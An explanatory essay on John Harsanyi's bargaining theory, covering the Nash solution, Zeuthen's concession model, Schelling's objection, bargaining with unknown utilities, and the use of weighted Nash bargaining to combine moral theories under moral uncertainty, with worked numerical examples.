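# John Harsanyi's bargaining theory and bargaining as a way to combine values for AI

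## Setting up a bargaining problem, and when Harsanyi would add utilities instead

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how rational parties settle the terms of an agreement that could benefit all of them. John Harsanyi (1920–2000), a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in Economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten, set out his version mainly in three works. In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956), he showed that an older model, in which the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession, leads to the same agreement that Nash had derived from axioms. A 1962 paper analysed bargainers who do not know each other's preferences. In his book *Rational Behaviour and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations* (1977), he made bargaining part of a general theory of rational behaviour,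 alongside a theory of ethics that adds people's utilities together and does not use bargaining.

### Parties, utilities and the fallback

Suppose two parties can cooperate in more than one way. They might be an employer and a union, or two states negotiating over trade, both examples from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). They have three options, A = (11, 2), B = (8, 4) and C = (2, 6), where the first number is how much party 1 values the option and the second is how much party 2 does. Party 1 likes A best, party 2 likes C best, and both rank B second.

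These numbers are utilities, and a party's choices among gambles determine them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, the banana gets 1 and the coconut gets 0. If this person would be equally happy with a strawberry or a gamble that gives a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If they would be equally happy with the strawberry or a gamble that gives a 20% chance of a banana and an 80% chance of a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.2. On this scale, the utility of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

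The endpoints 1 and 0 were arbitrary, and any other two would represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. A party's utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, and nothing in the fruit experiment connects one person's unit with another's. Equating one unit of party 2's utility with some number of party 1's is an interpersonal comparison, and the evidence for it has to come from something other than each person's own gambles.

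The parties may also agree to choose between options by lottery. A coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 6.5 for party 1 and 4 for party 2. That is worse than B for party 1 and no better for party 2, so they have no reason to use a lottery here. When two people want the same indivisible thing, though, a lottery may be the only deal that both accept. Mathematically, lotteries also fill in the space between the options, so the feasible outcomes form a solid region with no dents (a convex set).

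The last part of the problem is the disagreement point, or fallback, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In the example it is (0, 0). Either party can refuse, which rules out any agreement that leaves someone below their fallback. Nash also assumed that the two are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences fully.

### The agreement with the largest product

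Each party's gain from an agreement is its utility minus its fallback utility, and the Nash product is these gains multiplied together. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement with the largest product. The product is 11 × 2 = 22 for A, 8 × 4 = 32 for B and 2 × 6 = 12 for C. No lottery over the three options has a larger product than B, so B is the Nash solution.

Why multiply? Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. In plain words they are:

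- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an outcome if another one would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from either side, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utilities does not change which agreement they reach.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes they would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

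Nash numbered only three of these axioms. He built scale invariance into the set-up by setting both players' utilities to zero at the fallback and leaving the units open. Later writers list it as a separate axiom.

The example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us divide party 1's utilities by 8 and party 2's by 4, so B becomes (1, 1), A becomes (1.375, 0.5) and C becomes (0.25, 1.5). In these units, no feasible outcome has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and B otherwise would have a product above 1, which is impossible because B has the largest product. The feasible region therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every outcome in that square were available, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). Removing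 the outcomes that aren't feasible leaves B available, so by independence the parties still choose it.

The utilitarian sum, which adds the parties' utilities (weighted if necessary), satisfies three of the four conditions but fails scale invariance.

| Rule and units | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original units | 13 | 12 | 8 | A |
| Sum, party 2's utilities × 2 | 15 | 16 | 14 | B |
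| Sum, party 2's utilities × 4 | 19 | 24 | 26 | C |
| Product, original units | 22 | 32 | 12 | B |
| Product, party 2's utilities × 2 | 44 | 64 | 24 | B |
| Product, party 2's utilities × 4 | 88 | 128 | 48 | B |
| Product, original units, fallback (8, 0) | 6 | 0 | ruled out | A |

The first three rows show the same preferences for party 2 in different units, yet a different option has the highest sum in each row. Adding utilities therefore requires deciding which of those units matches party 1's, which is an interpersonal comparison. Maximizing the product doesn't require that decision, because doubling party 2's utilities doubles every product, so the same option still has the highest one.

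The Nash solution needs a fallback instead. In the last row, party 1 has an outside offer worth 8. B now gives party 1 no gain and C gives it a loss, so the Nash solution moves to A and party 2 gets 2 instead of 4. The outside offer doesn't change which option has the largest sum, because subtracting the same fallback from every option leaves their order unchanged.

Nash's own example of barter shows the same contrast. Bill and Jack swap small possessions, and at the Nash solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so someone maximizing the sum of the raw numbers would leave it with Bill, for gains of 14 and 4. That has a higher sum (18 against 17) but a lower product (56). The product depends on proportional changes, and handing over the ball reduces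 Bill's gain by a seventh but increases Jack's by a quarter. The higher sum means nothing by itself, because Nash tells the reader to regard the two utility scales as arbitrary.

If the parties should not count equally, the condition to drop is symmetry. The weighted Nash solution raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight, which could be its share of the population. If party 1 has three times the weight of party 2, and they must choose one of the three options outright, A scores 11³ × 2 = 2,662, against 2,048 for B and 48 for C. These weights set how much each party counts rather than an exchange rate between units of utility, and the weighted solution still does not depend on the units used.

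### Harsanyi's case for adding

In 1955, a year before the bargaining paper, Harsanyi published a theorem that supports adding utilities instead. It assumes that individuals and society all rank outcomes by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every individual is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also prefers one outcome to another whenever at least one individual does and nobody has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

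Gustafsson and Kowalczyk again use fruit to illustrate the argument, which compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann's chance of an apple and Bob's chance of a strawberry are the same in both tosses, so both people are indifferent between the tosses, and society must be too. Society also goes by expected utility, so if the social utility of two coconuts is set at zero, the value of the apple and the strawberry together must equal the value of the apple alone plus the value of the strawberry alone. The value of each alone is the recipient's utility times a constant, which is that person's weight.

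A society that ranked outcomes by the Nash product would break one of these conditions. The coin toss between A and C gives expected utilities of 6.5 and 4, whose product is 26, while A's product is 22 and C's is 12. The society would therefore prefer the toss to either outcome, but no one who maximises expected utility ranks a gamble above each of its prizes. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin for a good only one person can have may be fairer than giving it to either outright. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject the condition.

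The theorem also does not fix the weights, so interpersonal comparisons are still needed. Amartya Sen argued in 1976 that utilities derived from choices among gambles need not measure how well off a person is, in which case their sum is not a sum of welfare. Weymark (2008) agrees in *Harsanyi, John Charles*, and this seems right about the theorem taken alone. Weymark adds that ideas elsewhere in Harsanyi's writings can connect these utilities to welfare.

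Harsanyi also explained how people compare utility between individuals. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he points out that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and must decide who needs it most. They do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place, with that person's tastes, education and upbringing, and asking how satisfied they would then be. This assumes that people's basic reactions are much alike once such differences are taken into account. He admitted that the method is easy to get wrong, as when someone who hates seafood judges a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust.

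### The 1977 book

Harsanyi says in the book's *Preface* (1977) that he finished a first version in 1963 and revised it several times. He wanted to solve a problem with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's original theory of games, which gave a unique answer for only a few kinds of game. In two earlier papers, *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* and *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966), he added postulates about what rational players may expect of one another, and claimed that these gave a definite solution for every class of game.

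The book divides its theory into three branches. Individual decision theory covers one person pursuing their own utility. Ethics covers the rational pursuit of society's common interests. Game theory covers two or more people who each pursue their own interests and must take into account that the others are doing the same. The chapter on ethics comes early, in the part on preliminaries. The Nash solution for two parties is in chapter 8, in the part on solutions for particular classes of games, and chapter 10 extends it to any number of parties.

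In that chapter, *n-Person simple bargaining games* (1977), all the players must agree on one outcome, or each receives a fallback. The Nash solution is again the outcome with the largest product of gains, now multiplied across all the players. Harsanyi argues for it on the grounds that no pair of players would want to renegotiate the deal between themselves. If everyone else's payoffs are held fixed, the pair faces a two-party problem, which they should settle by the two-party Nash solution.

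Suppose three people divide 12 coins, value each coin equally, and have fallbacks of 0, 0 and 3. The product of their gains over these fallbacks is largest when each gains 3, so they receive 3, 3 and 6. This division passes the pairwise test for the first and third people. Together they hold 9 coins, and after covering their fallbacks of 0 and 3, splitting the other 6 equally gives them 3 and 6 again. A division of 2, 4 and 6 fails the test because the first two people hold 6 coins together and would split those equally.

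The outcome with the largest product always passes this test because, with the other payoffs fixed, their gains are a constant factor, so the pair's own product must also be as large as possible. If the boundary of the feasible region is smooth, the reverse also holds, and an outcome that every pair would leave alone has the largest product overall. Lensberg (1988), in *Stability and the Nash solution*, later turned the idea into an axiom for groups of any size and showed that it can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. That strengthens the case for the product, since independence was the condition Nash thought needed explaining.

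Chapter 10 assumes that no smaller group can make a separate deal. Harsanyi needed a more complex theory for cases where such groups, or coalitions, can act alone, and he develops it in the next three chapters.

The opening chapter, *Bargaining-equilibrium analysis* (1977), describes what determines a bargain: the rewards and penalties that players can provide for each other, what they must give up to provide them, and how willing each player is to take risks. Harsanyi calls the result a balance of power, which is suitable for a prediction. The ethical branch doesn't use this analysis because a moral judgement, as Harsanyi understood it, has to leave out the judge's own position. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is a millionaire has expressed only a personal preference. To judge morally, he must choose as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and a rational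 person in that position picks the system with the highest average utility.

If we assume, for this example only, that the original units are comparable, someone with an equal chance of being either party expects 6.5 from A, 6 from B and 4 from C, and chooses A. The calculation doesn't use the fallback, so neither party gains from being able to walk away.

Harsanyi says in the reprinted essay that altruists can find themselves in a game just as easily as egoists if their altruistic goals differ, so the division is not between selfish and unselfish people. But he also thought that people's moral preferences would tend to coincide once they agreed on the facts and on how to convert one person's utility into another's, which would leave moral judges little to bargain over. His later work on moral rules keeps this division. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, describes a scheme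 in which society first chooses the moral code that would maximise the sum of utilities if everyone followed it, and individuals then pursue their own interests within its limits. Ordinary bargaining would belong to the second stage.

Using the Nash solution to settle an ethical question therefore departs from Harsanyi's own practice, even though he defended the mathematics. Later writers have still used it, both to combine moral theories in an imagined assembly called the moral parliament and to combine the values of the many people one AI system is meant to serve. They do so because Harsanyi compared utilities by imagining being someone else, and nobody can imagine being a moral theory. The Nash product doesn't require comparing utilities, but it does require a fallback outcome, and it is far from obvious what a moral theory gets when bargaining fails.

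## Working out the agreement, with utilities known and unknown

Nash's axioms pick out an agreement but don't describe how two parties would reach it. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had described such a process in 1930, twenty years before Nash, with wage negotiations in mind. Harsanyi translated Zeuthen's model into modern utility terms and, in 1956, connected it with the Nash solution, as Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*.

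### Who concedes next

Suppose each party has made an offer. Party 1 can accept party 2's offer, or it can hold out for its own and risk a breakdown, which would leave both with their fallbacks. If the probability of a breakdown is p, holding out has an expected utility of (1 − p) × own offer + p × fallback. Party 1 gains by holding out only if this is more than the other side's offer would give it. The highest p it would accept is its risk limit:

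risk limit = (own offer − other's offer) ÷ (own offer − fallback)

Each party calculates its limit in its own utility. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party with the lower limit concedes next. Suppose the options are A = (11, 2), B = (8, 4) and C = (2, 6), and both fallbacks are zero. Party 1 opens with A and party 2 with C.

| Round | Offers | Party 1's limit | Party 2's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
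| 1 | A against C | (11 − 2) ÷ 11 = 0.82 | (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.67 | Party 2 moves to B |
| 2 | A against B | (11 − 8) ÷ 11 = 0.27 | (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0.50 | Party 1 accepts B |

The rule compares the two parties' limits, which are probabilities and have the same meaning for both, so it doesn't require comparing their utilities. Doubling all of party 2's utilities doubles the top and bottom of its fraction and leaves its limit unchanged.

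To see why the process ends at the Nash solution, set both fallbacks to zero and call party 1's offer x and party 2's offer y. Party 1 has the lower limit when

- [u₁(x) − u₁(y)] ÷ u₁(x) < [u₂(y) − u₂(x)] ÷ u₂(y), which is the same as
- 1 − u₁(y) ÷ u₁(x) < 1 − u₂(x) ÷ u₂(y), which is the same as
- u₁(x) × u₂(x) < u₁(y) × u₂(y).

The last line compares the Nash products of the two offers, so the party with the lower limit is always the one whose offer has the smaller product. It can pass the obligation to concede to the other side only by making an offer with a larger product than the other side's. In round 1 the products were 22 for A and 12 for C, so party 2 needed an offer with a product above 22. It offered B, which has a product of 32. No feasible offer has a larger product, so party 1 cannot pass the obligation back.

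Instead of moving to B at once, party 2 could have offered a lottery with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of C, which has expected utilities of 4.4 and 5.2 and a product of 22.9. The limits would then be 0.60 for party 1 and 0.62 for party 2, so party 1 would have to concede next. Smaller concessions take more rounds, but each one raises the highest product offered so far, and the parties still reach B as long as the steps do not shrink towards zero.

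When the parties haggle over a single price without lotteries, the result needs one more condition. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, point out that the product has a single peak if both utilities are concave, meaning that each further dollar is worth no more to a party than the one before. Otherwise it may have several peaks, and bargainers who consider only small changes can get stuck at a lower one.

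The risk limit also explains why a party that dislikes risk gets less. Suppose two people are splitting a pie and get nothing if they disagree. Party 1 is neutral about risk, so its utility is its share, x. Party 2's utility is the square root of its share, 1 − x, so it would be as happy with a guaranteed quarter of the pie as with a coin toss for all of it. If each demands 60%, party 1's limit is 0.33 and party 2's is 0.18, so party 2 concedes first. At the Nash solution, party 1 gets two thirds of the pie. Party 2 gets less even though it may want pie just as much, because the calculation uses only utilities derived from choices among gambles.

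### The assumptions behind the concessions

In round 1 of Zeuthen's model, party 1 weighs its own offer against accepting C in full, even though party 2 is about to offer B. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that the model works over many rounds only if the parties "almost perversely ignore" the concessions already made and keep thinking about total surrender. He thought it could also be read as a theory of a single round.

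Dias and Vetschera found another problem. Each side worries that the other will walk out, but neither considers walking out itself. If the fallback is the worst outcome for both, neither has a reason to leave. Rational parties who knew this would put the probability of a breakdown at zero, and the threat that drives concessions would disappear. Dias and Vetschera fix this by letting better outside offers arrive during the talks, which could give either side a reason to quit.

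These objections weaken Zeuthen's model as a description of how people haggle, but they don't affect the algebra or Nash's axioms, so the Nash solution can survive them. A different gap in the argument affects both theories. It doesn't explain why the party with the lower limit should be the one to concede. In round 2, party 1 could still refuse to move from A if it were confident that party 2 would concede first.

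Harsanyi filled this gap in 1956 with a symmetry postulate, the assumption that both sides follow the same rules of behaviour because they share the same principles of rationality or are subject to the same psychological laws. For example, he thought everyone would expect two firms with the same costs, size, capital and personalities to agree on equal profits, since neither would give the other better terms than it could get in return.

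### Schelling's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling attacked the postulate in a 1958 paper, *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, and again in an appendix to his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He accepted that an equal split is consistent with rationality but denied that an unequal split shows anyone to be irrational.

Suppose A and B can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it, and that dollars are proportional to utility for both. They quickly settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. Accepting $20 was not a mistake for B, given that B correctly expected A to insist on $80. A also correctly expected B to settle for $20, and each knew what the other expected. If B had held out for $50 while A was sure of getting $80, there would have been no deal. Perhaps both had seen a notice that two other people had split their money 80 to 20. That may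 be an odd reason to expect the same split, but once each expects the other to act on it, neither does better by ignoring it.

Schelling then considered an objection to his own example. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent with something for each person, so two people would seem to need luck to settle on the same unequal one. He answered that people are good at this kind of coordination. When he asked more than 40 people to try to name the same positive number without communicating, about 40% of them chose the same one. People use whatever clue stands out, and Schelling called the outcome it points to a focal point. Equality is one such clue, and it may be the best one when the parties have only the mathematics to go on. Even then, mathematicians disagree about which point is the symmetrical one. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, for example, had proposed a different solution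 from Nash's.

He also objected that real parties rarely have the same moves available. He imagined two bargainers, who may be equally clever, in a room with a one-way turnstile. The one standing nearer the turnstile can win by writing down a demand for $80 and leaving. That bargainer can no longer change the demand, so the one still in the room must take $20 or nothing.

Harsanyi replied in 1961. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, he proposed a stronger standard of rationality, under which behaviour in a game depends only on the payoffs and never on irrelevant features of the surroundings. The notice about the other pair then can't matter, and since the payoffs look the same from both sides, the split must be equal. In the same paper he promised to extend his theory to games without binding agreements. That project eventually led to a 1988 book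 with Reinhard Selten, in which they looked for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.)

Schelling had already answered this in the appendices to his book. If everybody accepts some theorist's rule for choosing among equilibria, following it is rational, but so would be following a different rule that everybody accepted. This seems right. The 80–20 pair meet the ordinary standard, which is that each person does as well as possible given what the other will do. Harsanyi needed the stronger standard to exclude them, and he had to assume it.

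The two sides' later influence is harder to judge. In *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, Innocenti (2005) concludes that only Harsanyi's approach was fully developed afterwards. But Myerson ranks Schelling's focal point among the most important ideas in social theory and thinks Schelling's criticism helped start Harsanyi's work on games without binding agreements.

The objection weakens the Nash solution more as a prediction than as a recommendation. An arbitrator who wants to treat two parties alike can adopt symmetry as a principle of fairness, whatever the parties would have done on their own. But Schelling also doubted the solution's use in arbitration. It treats the exchange rate between two people's utilities as arbitrary, so he took it to depend on those utilities being impossible to compare even in principle. If they are only difficult to compare, he saw little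 merit in a rule that ignores the comparison, and thought an arbitrator might do better to agree on a rough convention for making it.

### Unequal bargainers

Dias and Vetschera replace symmetry in Zeuthen's model with each party's confidence. A fully confident seller expects to get their asking price, a seller with no confidence expects to get the buyer's price, and most sellers expect something in between. When calculating a party's risk limit, the model uses the settlement that party expects in place of its own offer. A less confident party therefore expects to gain less by holding out, and its risk limit is lower.

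Zeuthen's original model is the case in which both parties are fully confident. With concave utilities, equally confident parties still reach the Nash solution at any level of confidence above zero. If one is more confident, they reach a weighted Nash solution, with weights proportional to their confidence. For example, if a buyer and seller are dividing a gain of $1, each values every cent equally, and the seller is twice as confident as the buyer, the seller gets 67 cents.

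That is the same division as in the pie example, where one party was risk-averse and the weights were equal. Taking the square root of a party's utility has the same effect on the product as halving its weight. An observer who sees only the final split therefore can't tell whether the party that got a third was cautious, unsure of itself or deliberately given less weight. Only the last of these is a decision about how much the party should count.

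### When one side can hide its utilities

Everything so far assumes that the parties know each other's utilities. If they don't, neither can work out the other's risk limit, and each has a reason to mislead the other.

Suppose the parties report their utilities and then carry out the Nash solution for the reported numbers. Party 1 says that B is worth 7 to it, when the true figure is 8. With the reported numbers, a lottery that gives A with probability q and B otherwise has a Nash product of (7 + 4q) × (4 − 2q). This is largest when q is 1/8, so the parties choose that lottery. Party 1's true expected utility rises from 8 to 8.375, and party 2's falls from 4 to 3.75. Because party 1 understated the value of the compromise, B, it looks more willing to risk a breakdown than it is.

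A bigger lie gains party 1 more, up to a point. If party 1 reports a figure just above 6.5, it gets about 8.8. If it reports 6, the compromise looks worse than a coin toss between A and C, and the Nash solution becomes a lottery over those two. Party 1 then gets 7.75 and party 2 gets 3.44, so both do worse than if party 1 had told the truth. To gain by lying, party 1 has to know party 2's utilities fairly well.

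Harsanyi took up the problem of unknown preferences in a 1957 discussion paper that became *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponent's Utility Function* (1962). He described the theory of Zeuthen and Nash as explaining what two rational bargainers can consistently expect of each other when they know each other's utilities, and he asked how those expectations change when they don't. In *The homeless observer*, Fontaine (2010) sees this as a change of direction in Harsanyi's work. Harsanyi had earlier asked how a social scientist could learn about other people's preferences, and his answer relied on imagining oneself in their place. Now the bargainers themselves lacked this information.

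Unknown preferences are difficult to handle because players must guess each other's guesses as well as each other's preferences. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, describes two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since that affects firm 2's price, then on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end. The number of beliefs also grows quickly with the number of players. In a group of ten, each person needs 9 beliefs about the others' payoffs and 81 about the others' beliefs.

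### Types

Harsanyi got around this problem by supposing that, before the game begins, a lottery assigns each player a type. The type covers everything private about that player, including their preferences, their resources and what they know about the others. All the players know the lottery's probabilities, but each sees only their own result, much as card players know what is in the deck but see only their own hand.

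Suppose an employer may be profitable or struggling, a union may be militant or mild, and both sides know these probabilities:

| | Militant union | Mild union |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable employer | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Struggling employer | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A profitable employer knows it is in the first row, so it thinks the union is militant with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. A struggling employer puts this at 40%. A militant union, reading down its own column, thinks the employer is profitable with probability two thirds. It therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the employer is 80% sure it faces a militant union, and a one-third chance that the employer is only 40% sure. The employer can repeat the union's calculation, and so on indefinitely, with every belief about beliefs derived from the same four numbers.

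This turned a problem that game theorists could hardly state into one they could analyse with existing methods, and the device is now standard. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls it the Harsanyi transformation. Its main limitation is the assumption that everyone's beliefs come from one shared set of probabilities. If the employer and the union would disagree about the table even with the same information, the calculation above fails. Harsanyi extended the theory to cover such cases, though most of his paper assumes agreement.

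Harsanyi was also clear that the transformation doesn't solve the new game. Harsanyi and Selten supplied a solution for bargaining in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). They modelled the negotiation as a game without binding agreements until a deal is struck, and kept only the outcomes that certain stable equilibria, or lotteries over them, can produce. From these outcomes, their axioms select the one with the largest generalised Nash product, which multiplies together the expected gains of every type each party might be, each raised to the power of that type's probability. This works like the weighted Nash solution, with each possible version of a party weighted by how likely it is.

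In the A/B/C example, suppose now that B is worth either 8 or 7 to party 1, with equal probability, and only party 1 knows which. If party 1 reported honestly, the ordinary Nash solution would be B when the value is 8 and the lottery with a 1/8 chance of A when it is 7. The generalised product of that plan is √8 × √7.5 × 3.875, or 30.02. But party 1 gains by saying 7 when B is worth 8, so it wouldn't report honestly. If it always says 7, the parties always use the lottery, and the product drops to 29.72.

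Choosing B whatever party 1 says gives a product of √8 × √7 × 4, or 29.93. No other plan that gives party 1 no reason to lie has a higher product, even if the plan can use C or the fallback as a deterrent. Party 2 therefore gets its full 4. A party 1 that values B at 7 is worse off, because it gets 7 instead of the 7.5 it would have had if party 2 could have checked its claim.

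## Bargaining between moral theories in a moral parliament

People can be unsure which moral theory is right, just as they can be unsure whether it will rain. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry, but she divides her credence (her degree of belief) among four moral views:

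| View | Credence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she has the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she has the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Neither method accounts for how wrong a dish might be. Expected choiceworthiness does, because it averages how good each dish is according to each view, weighted by her credence in that view. The curry probably scores highest, since the other dishes are seriously wrong according to the views that prohibit them.

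But averaging requires a common scale, and it is hard to say how much lost pleasure would be as bad as breaking an absolute ban on pork. Averaging can also lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory that Kira thinks is almost certainly false determines the result because so much is at stake according to that theory.

### Seats in proportion to credence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate some income to research on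 risks to humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly.

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to offer even that. Bostrom therefore supposed that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Delegates with a tenth of the seats can then give an option a 10% chance of winning, so their votes are worth bargaining for. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins, so nobody has to act on the result of a lottery.

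Newberry and Ord date the idea to 2006. They developed it further and kept the secret rule. They expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it. That is a plausible guess about how the talks would go, but they don't derive it from a rule. Bostrom called his own model a metaphor and "a bit under-determined", and neither version determines what the delegates would agree to.

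Voting on two options at a time can also fail to produce a consistent ranking of all the options. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of seats and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Credences as bargaining weights

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) drop the vote and make the bargaining precise by using the weighted Nash solution, with the credence in each theory as its weight. A theory's utilities come from how it ranks gambles, as a person's do. This excludes theories that don't rank gambles by expected utility, such as one ranking them only by their worst possible result, but expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

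The Nash solution doesn't depend on anyone's units, so the theories need no common scale. It also doesn't depend on how finely Kira divides her theories. Suppose she notices that her human-welfare view has two versions, which agree about dinner, and gives each 20%. If she followed the most likely theory, she would now switch from pork pie to linguine. But the weighted product stays the same, because gain^0.2 × gain^0.2 = gain^0.4.

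The fallback is harder. When two people fail to agree, something happens next, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if two theories in one person's head failed to agree. They treat the fallback as something to choose by its results, and suggest these candidates:

- each theory's worst outcome among the available options, even if no single option is the worst for all of them;
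- a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a probability equal to the credence in that theory;
- an outside default, such as doing nothing or doing what would be best apart from morality.

In one of their examples, two theories assign three options the utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). With the worst outcomes as the fallback, the compromise in the middle wins if the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.9, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of theory 1's favourite and a one-third chance of the compromise. Other fallbacks change the range:

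| Fallback | Its utilities | Credences in theory 1 at which the compromise wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | (0, 0) | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Lottery over favourites, with credence p in theory 1 | (p, 1 − p) | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| A default that suits theory 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the second row, the delegates of a theory with 60% credence already expect 0.6 if the talks fail. The compromise offers them only 0.1 more, so they can hold out for some chance of their favourite option. In the third row, the default lets theory 1's delegates do the same even when their theory has much lower credence.

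If we treat the utilities as being on a common scale, the compromise has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.7 and the other options have p and 1 − p. Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore also leads to the compromise when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the example doesn't by itself favour bargaining over that approach.

Using the worst outcomes has a further drawback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

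| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the last option, but if Abdullah's credence is evenly split between the two theories, including it changes the result. Without it, the theories' worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9. Including it lowers the first of these worst outcomes to −50. Cash then beats eradication, because the product of its gains is 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585. The remedy is to ignore any option that is no better than another on either theory and worse on at least one, and then take each theory's worst outcome from the remaining options.

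### One decision or two

A more serious problem is how to divide life into decisions. Jenny can either kill one person or let two die. She can also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, whose utilities come first in the table, and a common-sense morality:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
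| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Suppose first that Jenny takes the decisions separately. Each decision has two options, and the theories disagree about which is better. We can rescale the utilities so that each theory's favourite is worth 1 and the other option 0. If each theory's fallback is its worst outcome, and theory 1's favourite has probability q, the weighted product is q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), where p is the credence in theory 1. This is largest when q = p, so each theory's favourite gets a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Jenny's credences are equal, so she should toss a fair coin for each decision.

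The two tosses have an expected utility of 0 on both theories. There is a one in four chance that Jenny will kill someone and give the money to homeless people, an outcome with a utility of −9 on both theories. If she makes the decisions together, she can let two people die and reduce extinction risk. This is the Nash solution, and it has a utility of 9 on both theories.

Expected choiceworthiness gives the same advice whether two decisions are considered separately or together, as long as the value of each choice doesn't depend on the other. A bargaining theorist could combine all the decisions in a person's life, but nobody can plan a whole life at once. Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for their parliament, and suggest using common sense to set the scope of each session.

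*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a more definite answer, which is that a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can decide both matters at once, so she should choose the compromise. This works for the case as described, but it helps her less if she learns about the $1 million only after making the first decision.

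### Logarithms and moral risk

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the option with the largest weighted product also has the largest value of

p₁ × log(gain₁) + p₂ × log(gain₂) + …

This has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, except that it averages the logarithm of each theory's gain. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an option that does fairly well on every theory can beat one that does very well on some and badly on others.

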